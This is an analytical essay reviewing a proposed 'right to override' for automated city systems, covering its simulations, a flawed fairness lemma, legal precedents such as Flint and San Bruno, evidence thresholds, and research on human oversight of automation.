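Mushkani tested R2O in three simulations, all with synthetic data. The first covers a 24-hour power shortage in 15-minute steps. It divides customers into a protected group, who have medical or accessibility needs, and everyone else. The normal controller minimises a weighted penalty for cutting customers off, with weights that disadvantage the protected group. The fallback shares the cuts according to demand, subject to the cap, and reserves certain lines.

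| | Without R2O | With R2O |
|---|---|---|
| Total energy cut (MWh) | 76.51 | 76.51 |
| Cut from protected customers (MWh) | 49.72 | 14.22 |
| Cut from everyone else (MWh) | 26.78 | 62.29 |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |

Judging by these figures, everyone else uses about three times as much electricity as the protected customers, so the protected customers' proportional share of the cuts would be about 19 MWh. They lose more than two and a half times that amount without R2O, and about a quarter less than that amount with it.

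R2O therefore reverses the disparity, so that the protected group loses less than everyone else. That may well be right for people who depend on medical equipment. But a ratio of 0.69 for the protected group means a ratio of 1.45 for everyone else, which would trigger an override if the city had chosen to protect them instead. A city that wants to spare people with medical needs should decide openly how much less they ought to lose, because a threshold of 1.2 only limits how much more they can lose.

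The size of the improvement depends on the starting point. Mushkani built the normal controller to disadvantage the protected group, so the ratio of 5.61 mostly reflects his choice of weights. Real utilities usually try to spare hospitals and rotate the other cuts, so a fairer test would have started from that practice. The simulation also holds the total cut constant, so it can't show whether R2O would make a shortage harder to manage. Because the switch was automatic, a utility could probably get the same result by writing the fallback's rules into its ordinary shedding program, with no official or board involved.

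### The heating and traffic simulations

The heating simulation is the only one in which a person starts the override. Older people stay in a community centre until 10 p.m., but the timetable lowers the heating for the night at 8 p.m. Staff tell the system that people are still inside, and it holds a minimum temperature. This removes two hours of discomfort and raises the building's energy use by about 1.1%, from 6,920.5 to 6,997.5 kilowatt-hours.

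The result is plausible but follows almost directly from the set-up, since the two hours are the time between the setback and people leaving. The simulation assumes that staff notice the problem and know how to report it. The measure seems to count hours rather than people, so two cold hours would count the same for five visitors as for fifty. If the evening programme is regular, a caretaker could avoid the problem by correcting the timetable.

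The traffic simulation covers a four-by-four grid of streets with signals, crosswalks and one bus route. Its adaptive controller draws on two kinds of published method, one that uses a formula to favour traffic movements with long queues and room ahead, and one that learns signal timings by trial and error. R2O switches to the fallback if the median pedestrian wait near sensitive sites exceeds 60 seconds or if buses run too irregularly.

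| | Without R2O | With R2O |
|---|---|---|
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds |
| Mean pedestrian wait | 102.8 seconds | 54.6 seconds |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 seconds | 54.2 seconds |
| Average departure from the planned gap between buses | 1.59 minutes | 0.87 minutes |

The average pedestrian saves about 48 seconds and the average vehicle loses six. If each vehicle carries one person, total waiting falls as long as there are fewer than about eight vehicles for every pedestrian, and many main roads have more than that. A city might still prefer the fallback, because a long wait is harder on someone standing with a walking frame than on a driver. That is a judgement about whose time matters, which a simulation can't settle. The simulation also doesn't show how much of the improvement for buses came from the bus priority, which a city could introduce without R2O.

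The pedestrian figures also look odd. The fallback is supposed to limit a pedestrian's red light to 60 seconds. People who arrived at random during the red would wait about 30 seconds on average, and those who arrived during the walk signal wouldn't wait at all, yet the simulated mean is 54.6 seconds. Perhaps the figure is a total for several crossings in one trip, or includes periods when the normal controller was running. Mushkani doesn't explain it, but he promised to share the simulation code, which should show the reason.

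The three simulations give the same results every time they run with the same settings, so the results have no margin of error. Mushkani mentions further runs with different thresholds but gives no results from them, and he reports no test of the hazard rate or the 30-minute limit on lost access. None of the simulations includes an official judging whether a breach is serious or a board voting on a hold, so the human part of R2O remains untested.

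### A fairness guarantee that can fail

Mushkani also claims to prove, in Lemma 1, that if the fallback keeps the disparity ratio at or below the threshold at every step, the ratio for the whole period stays at or below the threshold too. This isn't true in general. The proof begins with each group's loss as a fraction of its demand at each step and ends with total losses as a fraction of total demand. Adding up the fractions for each step doesn't give the fraction of the totals, because a 50% cut removes more energy in an hour of high demand than in an hour of low demand.

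A shortage lasting two hours is enough to break the guarantee. Both groups lose 50% of their electricity in the first hour and 10% in the second:

| | Protected group's demand (MWh) | Its loss (MWh) | Others' demand (MWh) | Their loss (MWh) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | 9 | 4.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hour 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 4.6 (46%) | 10 | 1.4 (14%) | 3.29 |

The ratio is a perfect 1 in each hour, but over the two hours the protected group loses 3.29 times as much as everyone else because it used most of its electricity when the cuts were deepest.

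Real groups are unlikely to differ this much, but a smaller difference can also breach the cap. Suppose the protected group's demand is 6 MWh and then 4 MWh, while everyone else's is 4 MWh and then 6 MWh. The same percentage cuts remove 34% of the protected group's total demand and 26% of everyone else's, a ratio of 1.31.

The lemma does hold if both groups spread their demand over time in the same pattern, for example if each uses 60% of its electricity in the first hour and 40% in the second. It also holds if everyone else loses the same percentage at every step, because the timing of demand then doesn't matter.

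Applying the cap to running totals would fix this. Before each cut, the operator would add up each group's demand and losses since the shortage began, then choose a cut that keeps the ratio between the groups' total percentage losses under 1.2. In the milder example, the operator would take 0.2 MWh from the protected group in the second hour instead of 0.4, and 0.8 MWh from the others instead of 0.6. Total losses would then be 32% and 28% of demand, a ratio of 1.14.

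Even a cumulative cap can be impossible to meet. In the first example, the operator has to cut 5 MWh in the first hour, when everyone outside the protected group is using only 1 MWh. Even if the others lost that 1 MWh and took the whole cut in the second hour, the protected group would still lose 40%, compared with 20% for the others. The operator would have to make up the difference in a later shortage.

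A cap at every step also rules out ordinary rotation. Suppose four neighbourhoods with equal demand each lose power for an hour in turn, and the protected group lives in one of them. During its hour, that group loses all its power while the others lose none, so the ratio is infinite. After four hours they have all lost the same amount and the ratio is 1. The rule in the lemma would forbid this fair rota but allow the unfair cuts in the first example. A cap on the totals, checked at the end of each full rotation, would allow the rota.

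### The right to contest automated decisions

Legal scholars were arguing for ways to challenge automated decisions before Mushkani proposed R2O. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue that people in the United States should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, as people in the European Union already do. They model this right on due process, the principle that people are entitled to a fair procedure when a decision seriously affects them.

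A resident's right to override can be classified along two axes. The first runs from rules, whose content is fixed in advance, to standards, which somebody interprets case by case. The second runs from procedural rights, such as notice and a hearing, to substantive rights, which concern the outcome itself.

R2O combines these types. The threshold of 1.2 is a rule, while "material, persistent, or systemic" harm is a standard. The policy articles are mostly procedural, but the fallbacks are substantive because they guarantee a warm room or a regular walk signal. Using rules for quick decisions and a standard for the slower board makes sense because the board has time to consider harms that nobody thought to measure. But Mushkani weakens this advantage by requiring the board to cite a monitor too.

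An individual right is an awkward fit for shared equipment. If one resident successfully disputes the timing of a traffic signal, the wait changes for everyone at the junction, whereas a successful dispute over a credit-card charge leaves other people's bills alone. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri call for group rights to contest AI systems because these systems affect neighbourhoods and communities as well as individuals. A group right is much closer to R2O, and the civic board is one form it could take. The board would need a fair way to choose who speaks for the neighbourhood, which Mushkani doesn't describe.

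Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, draws on 168 legal cases to argue that people who want to contest a decision need access to the evidence behind it as well as an explanation. Someone told that her risk score was 0.73 can't check the score or test alternatives without that evidence.

R2O would publish its indicators on a public dashboard in near real time. A resident might read there that her district's disparity ratio is 1.1, but she would need the underlying data to find out whether the true figure was 1.3. R2O's policy requires detailed logs and reports for each override, but a resident whose request is refused might get neither, because no override took place.

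### The Right to AI and the civic board

R2O also grew out of a broader political argument. In *Position*, Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) propose a "Right to AI", under which communities would help govern the AI systems that shape their lives. They describe four tiers of participation. In the lowest, people are consumers who can fill in a feedback form. In the second, companies take some advice from users. The government has control in the third tier, and citizens have it in the fourth.

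R2O spans most of this range. A resident's request resembles the feedback form, the municipal pause is government control, and the board would approach citizen control if residents had a majority on it. The Right to AI paper recommends that local AI councils start as advisers and perhaps gain the power to decide later. R2O gives its board a 30-day hold from the start, so its members would have no time to learn the job before their decisions took effect.

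Critics of local control argue that citizen boards may lack expertise or favour their own area. Mushkani and colleagues reply that such boards would work alongside central regulation and that good mediation can limit local bias. The criticism is partly valid for road networks, where a board that stops a scheme from sending traffic down one street may divert it to the next. R2O reduces the risk by restricting the board to fallbacks that engineers have already tested. The board can't write its own signal timings, but it could still hold a scheme for selfish reasons. Mushkani lists strategic overrides among the problems a real deployment would have to solve.

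Residents could also influence the thresholds. Mushkani (2025), in *Urban AI Governance Must Embed Legal Reasonableness for Democratic and Sustainable Cities*, suggests setting such limits through several months of open online deliberation, with versions for people who use screen readers or other languages. The paper also lists the frequency of successful citizen overrides as a technical benchmark. This figure would be hard to interpret, because a high one could mean that residents have real power or that the controllers are bad, while zero could mean that all is well or that nobody knows how to file a request.

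### Replies, revisions and pilots

Mushkani's preprint was still in its first version in February 2026, and there is no known published reply, city pilot or released simulation code. A city could test the human part of the proposal cheaply by running the monitors in shadow mode and asking an official and a volunteer board what they would have done about each breach. Their answers would not change any signals. The city could then measure how long they took, how often they agreed and whether they would have paused the system before the harm ended.

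Mushkani's later work gives citizens a weaker power. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) covers machine learning that scores streets or generates images of planned public spaces, not control systems. Its standing citizen groups, called deliberative cells, can recommend a pause but can't impose one. That weaker power may suit these uses better, since a misleading map usually leaves time for a council to decide. But it also means that Mushkani's most recent framework, which doesn't cite the R2O preprint, offers no support for R2O's binding hold.

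In other respects the later framework gives residents more than R2O does. They can start a review by complaining and can appeal to an independent body. A cluster of complaints that points to systematic harm can also trigger a pause. R2O could use the same trigger for harms such as a crossing countdown too short for slow walkers.

The framework draws on three years of work with community organisations in Montréal. In one project, residents rated pictures of streets individually and then discussed them in small groups. Some changed their ratings or came to understand the criteria differently, so the group's judgement was not just an average of their first opinions. A civic board might likewise settle on a different disparity threshold from the one its members, or their neighbours, would have chosen alone. That is a good reason for it to publish its reasoning along with the threshold. Mushkani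 leaves to future research the question of whether cities that adopt powers to pause a system ever use them.

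## How much evidence should an override require?

Mushkani offered 1.2 and one hazard in 10,000 hours as illustrations. A city that wanted its own thresholds could choose them by comparing the damage from leaving a harmful controller running with the damage from stopping a harmless one. The worse the first mistake is relative to the second, the less sure an official needs to be before she overrides the controller.

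### Comparing the two mistakes

Let p be the probability, on the evidence so far, that the system is causing harm. Let L be the loss from leaving it running if it is, and K the cost of overriding it if it isn't. The expected cost of leaving it alone is p × L, and the expected cost of overriding it is (1 − p) × K. Overriding is the better choice when

p × L > (1 − p) × K, or equivalently p > K/(K + L).

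L is a net figure, so it must be smaller if the override would remove only part of the harm or would burden other people even when justified.

Suppose an adaptive signal controller near a home for older people may be at fault. If it is, leaving it on for another week will add 50 hours of waiting for pedestrians, while a needless switch to fixed timings would add 5 hours for drivers. The official should switch if p, the probability that the controller is at fault, is above 5/55, or about 9%. On a busy main road, the same switch might delay drivers by 200 hours, which would raise the threshold to 200/250, or 80%. An official who thinks there is a 40% chance that the controller is at fault should therefore override it on the first road but not on the second.

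Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not. That is the right test when K and L are equal. If a city applied it to the quiet road, it would leave the controller running at probabilities between 9% and 50%, even though an override would have a lower expected loss.

American judges make a similar comparison when they decide whether to issue an order that holds until trial, and in 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner expressed it as a formula. Critics accused him of reducing legal judgement to arithmetic. Their objection partly applies here too, because the formula doesn't determine how many minutes of a driver's time are worth one minute of standing in the cold with a walking frame. But any threshold implies an answer to that question, and writing down L and K at least lets residents see the answer and argue with it.

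### Long holds and short pauses

A 30-day hold doesn't require stronger proof than a four-hour stop just because it lasts longer. If the controller delays pedestrians by a total of 50 hours a week and the fallback delays drivers by 5, the totals over four weeks are 200 and 20 hours, and the threshold is still 9%. The threshold rises only if K, the harm from the fallback, grows proportionally faster than L, the harm from the controller, for example because a fixed timetable fits the traffic less and less well. If L grows proportionally faster, as it does with a poison that builds up in the body, a longer hold requires less proof.

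A better reason to accept weaker evidence for a short pause is that the pause may produce stronger evidence. Suppose that L and K are both 10 hours of waiting per day. An official choosing between a 30-day hold and 30 days of normal running should choose the hold only if p is above 50%. But suppose three days on the fixed timings would reveal whether the controller was causing the long waits. The official could then extend the hold or switch the controller back on, depending on the result. A needless three-day pause adds 30 hours of waiting, while ignoring a real fault for the month adds 300, so the pause is worthwhile if p is above 30/330, or about 9%.

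This works only if someone uses the pause to measure something. If engineers could learn as much from existing logs while the controller ran, the pause would only prevent three days of possible harm, and the threshold would return to 50%.

### "Imminent and substantial endangerment"

American drinking-water law already lets a public body override an operator on incomplete evidence. To act under Section 1431 of the Safe Drinking Water Act (*Emergency Powers*, U.S. Code, 2019), the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must have "information" that a contaminant is in a public water system, or likely to enter it, and "may present an imminent and substantial endangerment to the health of persons". The EPA must also have information that state and local authorities "have not acted" to protect those people.

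The bar for using this emergency power is low. EPA's *Updated Guidance on Invoking Emergency Authority Under Section 1431* (2018) notes that the law uses the word "information" where several similar laws use "evidence". An endangerment is a risk of harm, so the risk must be imminent, but the illness may be years away, as with a chemical that causes cancer. A "substantial" endangerment doesn't require an estimate of how many people will fall ill, because reasonable cause for concern is enough. In a California case, a court found an endangerment from organisms that indicate a possible spread of disease, although nobody had yet reported being sick. The power does not extend to risks that are trivial, completely speculative or remote in time.

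The EPA, drawing on an earlier court ruling, accepts that either "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or "a greater risk of a lesser harm" can endanger the public, which expresses p × L in words. The law has no equivalent phrase for K, but it lets the agency choose among remedies that differ greatly in cost, from ordering an operator to take samples or warn the public to ordering a new water supply. A regulator with little evidence can start with the cheaper orders, for which the threshold is low. The recipient of an order has 45 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court.

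The agency may also consider how long it takes to act. If polluted groundwater will reach a well in several months, the danger can already count as imminent, because preparing an order and enforcing it in court may take that long. By the same reasoning, a regulator could act in winter on a load-shedding list that will put one district at risk the next summer.

### The seven months in Flint

In April 2014 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began to treat water from the Flint River. It did not add a corrosion inhibitor, so lead from old pipes leached into the water of a city of nearly 100,000 people. EPA Office of Inspector General's *Drinking Water Contamination in Flint, Michigan* (2016) reconstructs what the agency's regional office knew and when:

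| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2014 onward | Residents complain to the EPA about the water's colour and smell |
| February 2015 | A lead result of 6 parts per billion means the city must control corrosion, and the state tells the EPA that it does |
| April 2015 | The state admits that the city has no corrosion control |
| June 2015 | At least four homes have lead above 15 parts per billion, the level that requires action |
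| September 2015 | EPA headquarters recommends an emergency order, and the regional office declines |
| October 2015 | Flint goes back to Detroit's water |
| January 2016 | The EPA issues the order |

The inspector general concluded that the regional office had enough information, and the authority, to issue the order in June 2015. The EPA issued it seven months later, on 21 January 2016. Regional officials had believed that the law barred them from stepping in because Michigan was already acting on the problem. Under the EPA's own 1991 guidance, however, the agency should proceed if the state's action was inadequate.

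Michigan, meanwhile, was waiting for a second round of test results, due in August, and argued that Flint had up to five years to get its corrosion control right. Under the cost rule, these were poor reasons to wait. L included lasting damage to children's brains, while K was the price of bottled water, more testing and a corrosion inhibitor. L was so much larger than K that even a modest probability of widespread lead would have justified an override in the spring of 2015, and the probability was more than modest by June.

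Brau (2025), in *Coordinating Coordination Requirements in Environmental Emergency Action Provisions*, attributes much of the delay to how the law divides power. He compares the emergency provisions of six environmental statutes and finds that five each have their own rules for dealing with state and local authorities. Some require the EPA only to notify the state, others to consult it, and the most demanding to determine first that the state has not acted. Brau finds no good justification for the differences and recommends a single standard. He also notes that confusion was probably not the only cause, since Flint is a mostly poor community of colour with little political influence.

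After Flint, the inspector general asked for checklists to help officials recognise when to consider an order. The EPA responded with more examples but insisted that there is "no bright line test". Both positions were reasonable. A checklist might have prompted the regional office to consider an order in June, but a fixed number of contaminated homes could have given officials an excuse to wait until that number was reached. For a city's control systems, a threshold that requires an official to decide whether to override, and to give reasons if she decides not to, would reduce that risk.

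### A finding after a hearing

A utilities commission normally works to a more formal standard. California Public Utilities Code section 761 applies when the state's commission finds, "after a hearing", that a utility's equipment, practices or service are "unjust, unreasonable, unsafe, improper, inadequate, or insufficient". The section sets out a procedure but no degree of probability.

Section 761 covers much more than dangers to health. In *Dyke Water Co. v. Public Utilities Com.*, the California Supreme Court relied on it to hold that the commission could make a water company install meters. A load-shedding program or a thermostat scheme could therefore fall under the section for being unreasonable or inadequate, even if nobody was in danger. Using these broader grounds takes longer because the utility gets a hearing, where it can test the evidence against it. The wait is worthwhile when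 the change is expensive or will last for decades, but not when a pipe may be about to burst.

The commission faced that problem when a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, on 9 September 2010, killing several people. According to the CPUC, its executive director ordered the company four days later to run the pipeline, Line 132, at 20% below the pressure at which it had failed. In control-system terms, this was a forced change of setpoint. The commissioners approved the emergency instructions ten days after the order, in CPUC's *Resolution No. L-403* (2010), which cites the state constitution and other parts of the code but not section 761.

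Nobody yet knew why the pipe had failed. In December federal investigators reported that some of its seams had been welded only on the outside. Two days later, CPUC's *Safety Response to the National Transportation Safety Board Advisory* (2010) ordered further pressure cuts based on what it called a "preliminary finding". Both times, the commission acted quickly on evidence that would not have settled the matter at a hearing. It was right to do so, given the harm another explosion could cause.

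The pressure cuts could also do harm. In *Resolution L-406* (2010), adopted that October, the CPUC counted a possible gas shortage for some customers that winter as part of the emergency. ABC7 News reported that 35 hospitals in San Francisco and on the peninsula could lose their gas in very cold weather, and that the commission had voted to let its president raise the pressure on his own if necessary. K therefore depended on the weather. If L stayed at 50 while K rose from 5 on a mild September day to 200 on a freezing January night, the probability needed to justify the same cut would rise from 9% to 80%. An override that lasts into another season therefore needs a new estimate of K, even if nobody has learned anything new about the fault.

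### Chance in small groups

For unfair treatment, the probability p would often come from a disparity ratio. Suppose a city compares two groups of 200 households each month, and every household has the same 10% chance of losing power. On average, 20 households in each group lose it, but the actual number often differs by four or more in either direction. If 22 lose power in one group and 18 in the other, the ratio is 1.22, which is over Mushkani's default of 1.2 even though the program treats everyone alike. A ratio of 1.2 or more against a given group will occur by chance in about 27% of checks with 200 households per group, but in only about 0.1% with 5,000 per group.

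The city can also miss real unfairness when samples are small. If one group's true outage rate is 15% and the other's is 10%, the true ratio is 1.5, but a check of 200 households per group will measure a ratio below 1.2 about one time in five. Raising the threshold to 1.7 could reduce false alarms to about 5%, but the city would then miss a true ratio of 1.5 in about two checks out of three, so it needs more data to reduce both kinds of error.

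Counting households can exaggerate how much data there is. The figure of 0.1% assumes that households lose power independently, but they don't when a utility cuts whole feeders. If each group's 5,000 households are on 25 feeders, and each feeder has a 10% chance of being cut that month, the ratio will exceed 1.2 in about 40% of checks even if the program is fair. The city should therefore judge the ratio as based on 25 observations per group. It could combine a year or two of cuts to get more data, but it would have to wait that long for a result.

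### What an alarm is worth

More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With a 27% chance of a false alarm each month, a fair program has about a 98% chance of at least one within a year. In Mushkani's load-shedding simulation, the algorithm would check 96 times a day. Even a 0.1% chance per check would produce a false alarm about every ten days. Because consecutive checks share most of their data, the false alarms would come in clusters with longer gaps between them. But a city would use several monitors and track several groups at once, and each would add its own false alarms.

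An alarm is still evidence. Suppose that one program in ten really does have a ratio of 1.5 and the rest are fair, and that the city checks 200 households per group every month, using fresh data. A monthly check raises an alarm for 80% of the unfair programs and 27% of the fair ones. The probability that a program is unfair then rises with each alarm in a row:

| Alarms in a row | Probability that the program is unfair |
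|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 74% |
| 4 | 90% |

If an override does little enough harm for the threshold to be 9%, the official should act on the first alarm, but if the threshold is 80%, she should wait for the fourth. A gate that requires the same response to every breach of 1.2 will therefore allow some overrides too late and others too early.

The starting assumption matters a great deal. If only one program in a hundred is unfair, the probability that this one is unfair rises to about 3% after the first alarm, which isn't enough to justify even the less disruptive override. The operator's record, earlier test results and the way the program chooses feeders all count as evidence, because the official can use them to set the starting probability.

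### Hazards too rare to measure

Dangerous events pose the opposite difficulty, since there may be no data. To show with 95% confidence that a dangerous event happens less than once in 10,000 hours, an operator needs about 30,000 hours without one, or 3.4 years of continuous running. If the true rate were one per 10,000 hours, the operator would expect three events in that time and have about a 5% chance of seeing none. If one event occurs, the operator needs about 47,000 hours in total, or 5.4 years.

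Running many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for evidence. A hundred identical junctions accumulate 30,000 hours of operation in less than two weeks. But the junctions have to be alike in whatever causes the danger, and testing them for two weeks in June can't expose a fault that appears only when snow covers the detectors.

Residents can't prove the danger in advance either, although they need less data once something goes wrong. A dangerous incident in a controller's first month is a strong sign that it is unsafe, because a hazard that occurs on average once in 10,000 hours would cause one that early only about 7% of the time. Unless an incident happens, whichever side has to prove its case from experience, the operator or the residents, will lose for the first few years.

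### Who should have to prove it

SB 1011, the California bill on utility automation, would put the burden of proof on the utility, which would have to file a safety plan and complete the 18-month trial before using a high-risk system. The California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications suggested instead letting the utilities commission prohibit an AI model if it found that the model would harm safe, reliable and affordable service. The commission would then have to establish the harm.

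Neither version can provide certainty. An 18-month trial lasts about 13,000 hours, and completing it without an incident shows with 95% confidence only that the hazard is rarer than about one in 4,400 hours. Requiring a utility to demonstrate a rate below one in 10,000 hours before switching anything on would keep useful devices out of service for years, while a commission that had to demonstrate the danger might have to wait for an accident.

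Lawyers separate the duty to produce evidence from the duty to persuade. The operator should have the first duty in nearly every case, because it has the logs. A week after the San Bruno explosion, the commission had to write to PG&E for its list of the 100 highest-priority pipeline projects. The Los Angeles Times' *Regulators increase pressure on PG&E over pipelines* (2010) reported that the company had repeatedly referred to this list in its filings without providing it. A resident, who lacks the commission's legal powers, has little chance of getting such a document.

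The Flint order went further and drew conclusions from missing data. In November 2015 federal experts asked the city for measurements of its water quality and got no answer. In its *Emergency Administrative Order* to the city and state, the EPA wrote that it therefore had no assurance the contamination was under control, and that high lead levels were "presumed to persist" until sampling confirmed they had fallen. The order gave the city and state ten days to publish every lead result since January 2013. It also barred a switch to another water source until a written plan, open to public comment, showed that the city could run it safely.

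A city could treat its own systems in the same way. A resident who thinks a crossing makes her wait too long might submit a week of timings from her phone. The traffic department would then have ten days to publish the signal logs, and if it didn't, the official would presume that the resident was right. An operator whose controller works properly would lose almost nothing under this rule. The rule would also give operators a reason to keep records longer than the 90 days standard for some grid recordings.

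Once the data are public, comparing the possible harm from overriding the controller with the possible harm from leaving it on can settle any remaining doubt. If a fallback would cause little disruption or expense and the controller could do serious harm, the operator should have to show that the controller is probably safe. But if the override itself could be dangerous, such as disabling a generator's governor, the person requesting it should have to make a strong case for it.

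But a presumption against the operator can last a long time. Bloomberg Law reported that the EPA lifted the Flint order nearly a decade after issuing it, when samples met the federal standard for lead and the city had replaced more than 97% of its lead pipes. Ten years is probably defensible for poisoned water, but it would amount to a ban for a set of traffic signals. The operator needs to know from the start what evidence would end the hold.

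### Complaints as evidence

In Flint, complaints reached the EPA well before the first worrying lead result did. The complaints were a good reason to test the water, although they couldn't show how much lead was in it. A city that counts complaints to decide where to look may miss problems in neighbourhoods where people complain less readily.

New Yorkers report potholes, lack of heating and fallen trees through 311, a service that receives more than 3 million reports a year. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) found that residents' tendency to complain varied with their characteristics and neighbourhood. The study's model had no independent record of actual conditions to compare with the complaints, so a district with few complaints may have few problems or many that nobody reports.

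In *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022), Liu, Bhandaram and Garg separate how often problems occur from how readily residents report them, using only duplicate reports. Once somebody has reported a fallen branch, the city knows it exists, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area report what they see.

Suppose duplicate reports of a fallen branch arrive every two days on average in one district and every ten days in another. If people report at a steady rate, the first report will also take about two days in the first district and ten in the second. Now suppose a neighbour drags each branch away after ten days. Fewer than 1% of the branches in the first district will never be reported, compared with about 37% in the second. An official who compared the raw counts would think the second district had fewer fallen branches.

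*Scaling the Queue*, a May 2026 paper on using machine learning to sort New York's complaints, describes a study by Liu and colleagues of over 100,000 reports to the city's parks department and over 900,000 from Chicago. They found substantial socioeconomic disparities in how quickly people report, even after allowing for the type of incident. They worked with the parks department, which could use their estimates to change how it responds to reports. The sorting system in *Scaling the Queue* measures fairness relative to the number of complaints, so it would inherit these disparities unless somebody corrected the counts first.

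A fixed number of complaints is therefore a poor trigger for an override. If a city reviewed a signal controller after 20 complaints, a district whose residents report problems four times as readily as another's would get a review after a quarter of the harm. The city could divide each district's count by its estimated reporting rate, so that five complaints from the less vocal district would count as much as 20 from the other. *Equity in 311 Reporting* similarly suggests that a high complaint rate in an under-reporting neighbourhood may signal a more pressing problem than the same rate elsewhere.

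The correction relies on duplicate reports, which are informative when many people can see the same problem, such as a branch across a pavement, and will report it even if a neighbour already has. A tenant in a cold flat may be the only person who can report it, in which case there will be no duplicate. To find out about homes like hers, the city would have to install thermometers or send someone to knock on doors.

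## How do overrides go wrong?

Good evidence for an override helps only if someone notices the problem, understands it and responds in time. People often fail to do this, partly because of automation.

### The hardest cases and the least practice

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automating a plant can make its operators' work harder. Her subject was conventional control of industrial processes, not machine learning. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to people, including taking over when something goes wrong. Operators therefore face the hardest cases with little practice, because the controller handles everything else.

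An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. After years of watching automatic controls, an experienced operator may work like a beginner again, and then can't easily tell whether a swing in the readings comes from a fault in the plant or from her own correction. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that later recruits would never have those skills.

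Operators who take over also need to know what the system has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. FirstEnergy's alarms weren't working in 2003, so its staff would have needed much of their 20 minutes to find out what had happened.

People can't solve the problem by watching more closely either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even a motivated person can't pay effective attention to a display for more than about half an hour if it rarely changes. Operators therefore need an alarm, but somebody must notice when the alarm fails, and nobody at FirstEnergy did. Making staff write down the readings doesn't help much, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

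A controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If a heating pump is wearing out, the controller may run it longer and keep the rooms at 20°C until the first freezing night, when the pump can't keep up. Bainbridge recommended using software to detect unusual changes of this kind, and designing automatic systems so that their failures are obvious.

To keep operators' skills from fading, she suggested letting them control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A crude simulator can teach a system's basic behaviour, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for control-room staff to have at least five days of emergency training and drills a year. A city could run a few junctions on their fallback timings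 one morning a month to give engineers practice and check whether the timings still suit the traffic.

Bainbridge's paper is a short argument based on earlier studies, not a new experiment. It also doesn't show that people are the weak part of the system. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset, and that training and procedures succeed only because people adapt them. Bainbridge similarly noted that procedures can't cover every event, so operators have to fill the gaps. She also knew of an automated plant where the night shift switched the process to manual unless managers were present. This override was unauthorised, but it probably kept the staff in practice.

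### Forty-one policies that rely on people

Many laws rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world, most of them proposed or enacted laws. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by automated means, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He concluded that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably do what these policies ask.

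An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. Giving that employee real discretion may not improve the results. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When American judges override risk-assessment algorithms, they often do so to detain people whom the algorithm would have released, and they tend to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. None of the seven policies defined "meaningful" input.

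Green also argued that these policies can do harm, because an agency may adopt a faulty algorithm that a human check makes seem safe, and then blame the employee when the check fails. He also objected to relying on later review, because people have to request it after they have been harmed, and many don't know how. Mushkani's proposal, which lets residents file requests for an override, has the same weakness.

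Most of Green's examples come from courts, policing and child welfare, so his conclusion may be too pessimistic for traffic signals and heating. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have committed a crime if released, but an engineer who lengthens a green light can see the effect on the queue within minutes. That should help her learn when an override works, unless the harm is slow, such as older people gradually going out less. Green's conclusion doesn't always hold even in child welfare, where an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

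Green wanted agencies to justify each algorithm in writing and get public approval before using it. The main requirement was that the justification include evidence that the proposed human oversight works. A traffic centre might gather this evidence by inserting known errors into a simulation and counting how many the staff catch. Green's remedy is still a proposal.

### Do overseers catch mistakes?

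The EU-funded AI4REALNET project studies how people and AI can jointly run power grids, railways and air traffic. *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, CORDIS's official summary of the project's progress to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and software that simulates failures and cyberattacks. It gives no results on whether operators catch an AI system's mistakes.

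The project did fund a study of working grid operators. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) tested GridOptions, a program at TenneT, which runs the high-voltage grid in the Netherlands and much of Germany. GridOptions searches for ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours, and the operators decide what to do. All eight senior operators who used it took part, and each completed 11 small tasks in the control room. Four finished without trouble and the other four asked for some help. The group scored 90 out of 100 for performance and 69 for trust.

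The researchers acknowledged that none of the tasks included bad advice, so the study shows that operators can use the program but not that they would know when to ignore it. The program's design may help, because it presents evidence for and against several options instead of a single recommendation to accept or reject. Operators also need time to check advice. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026), a later design study at TenneT, found that as an overload approaches, the forecast becomes more certain but time pressure on operators rises. Operators who wait for a more certain forecast therefore have less time to check a plan.

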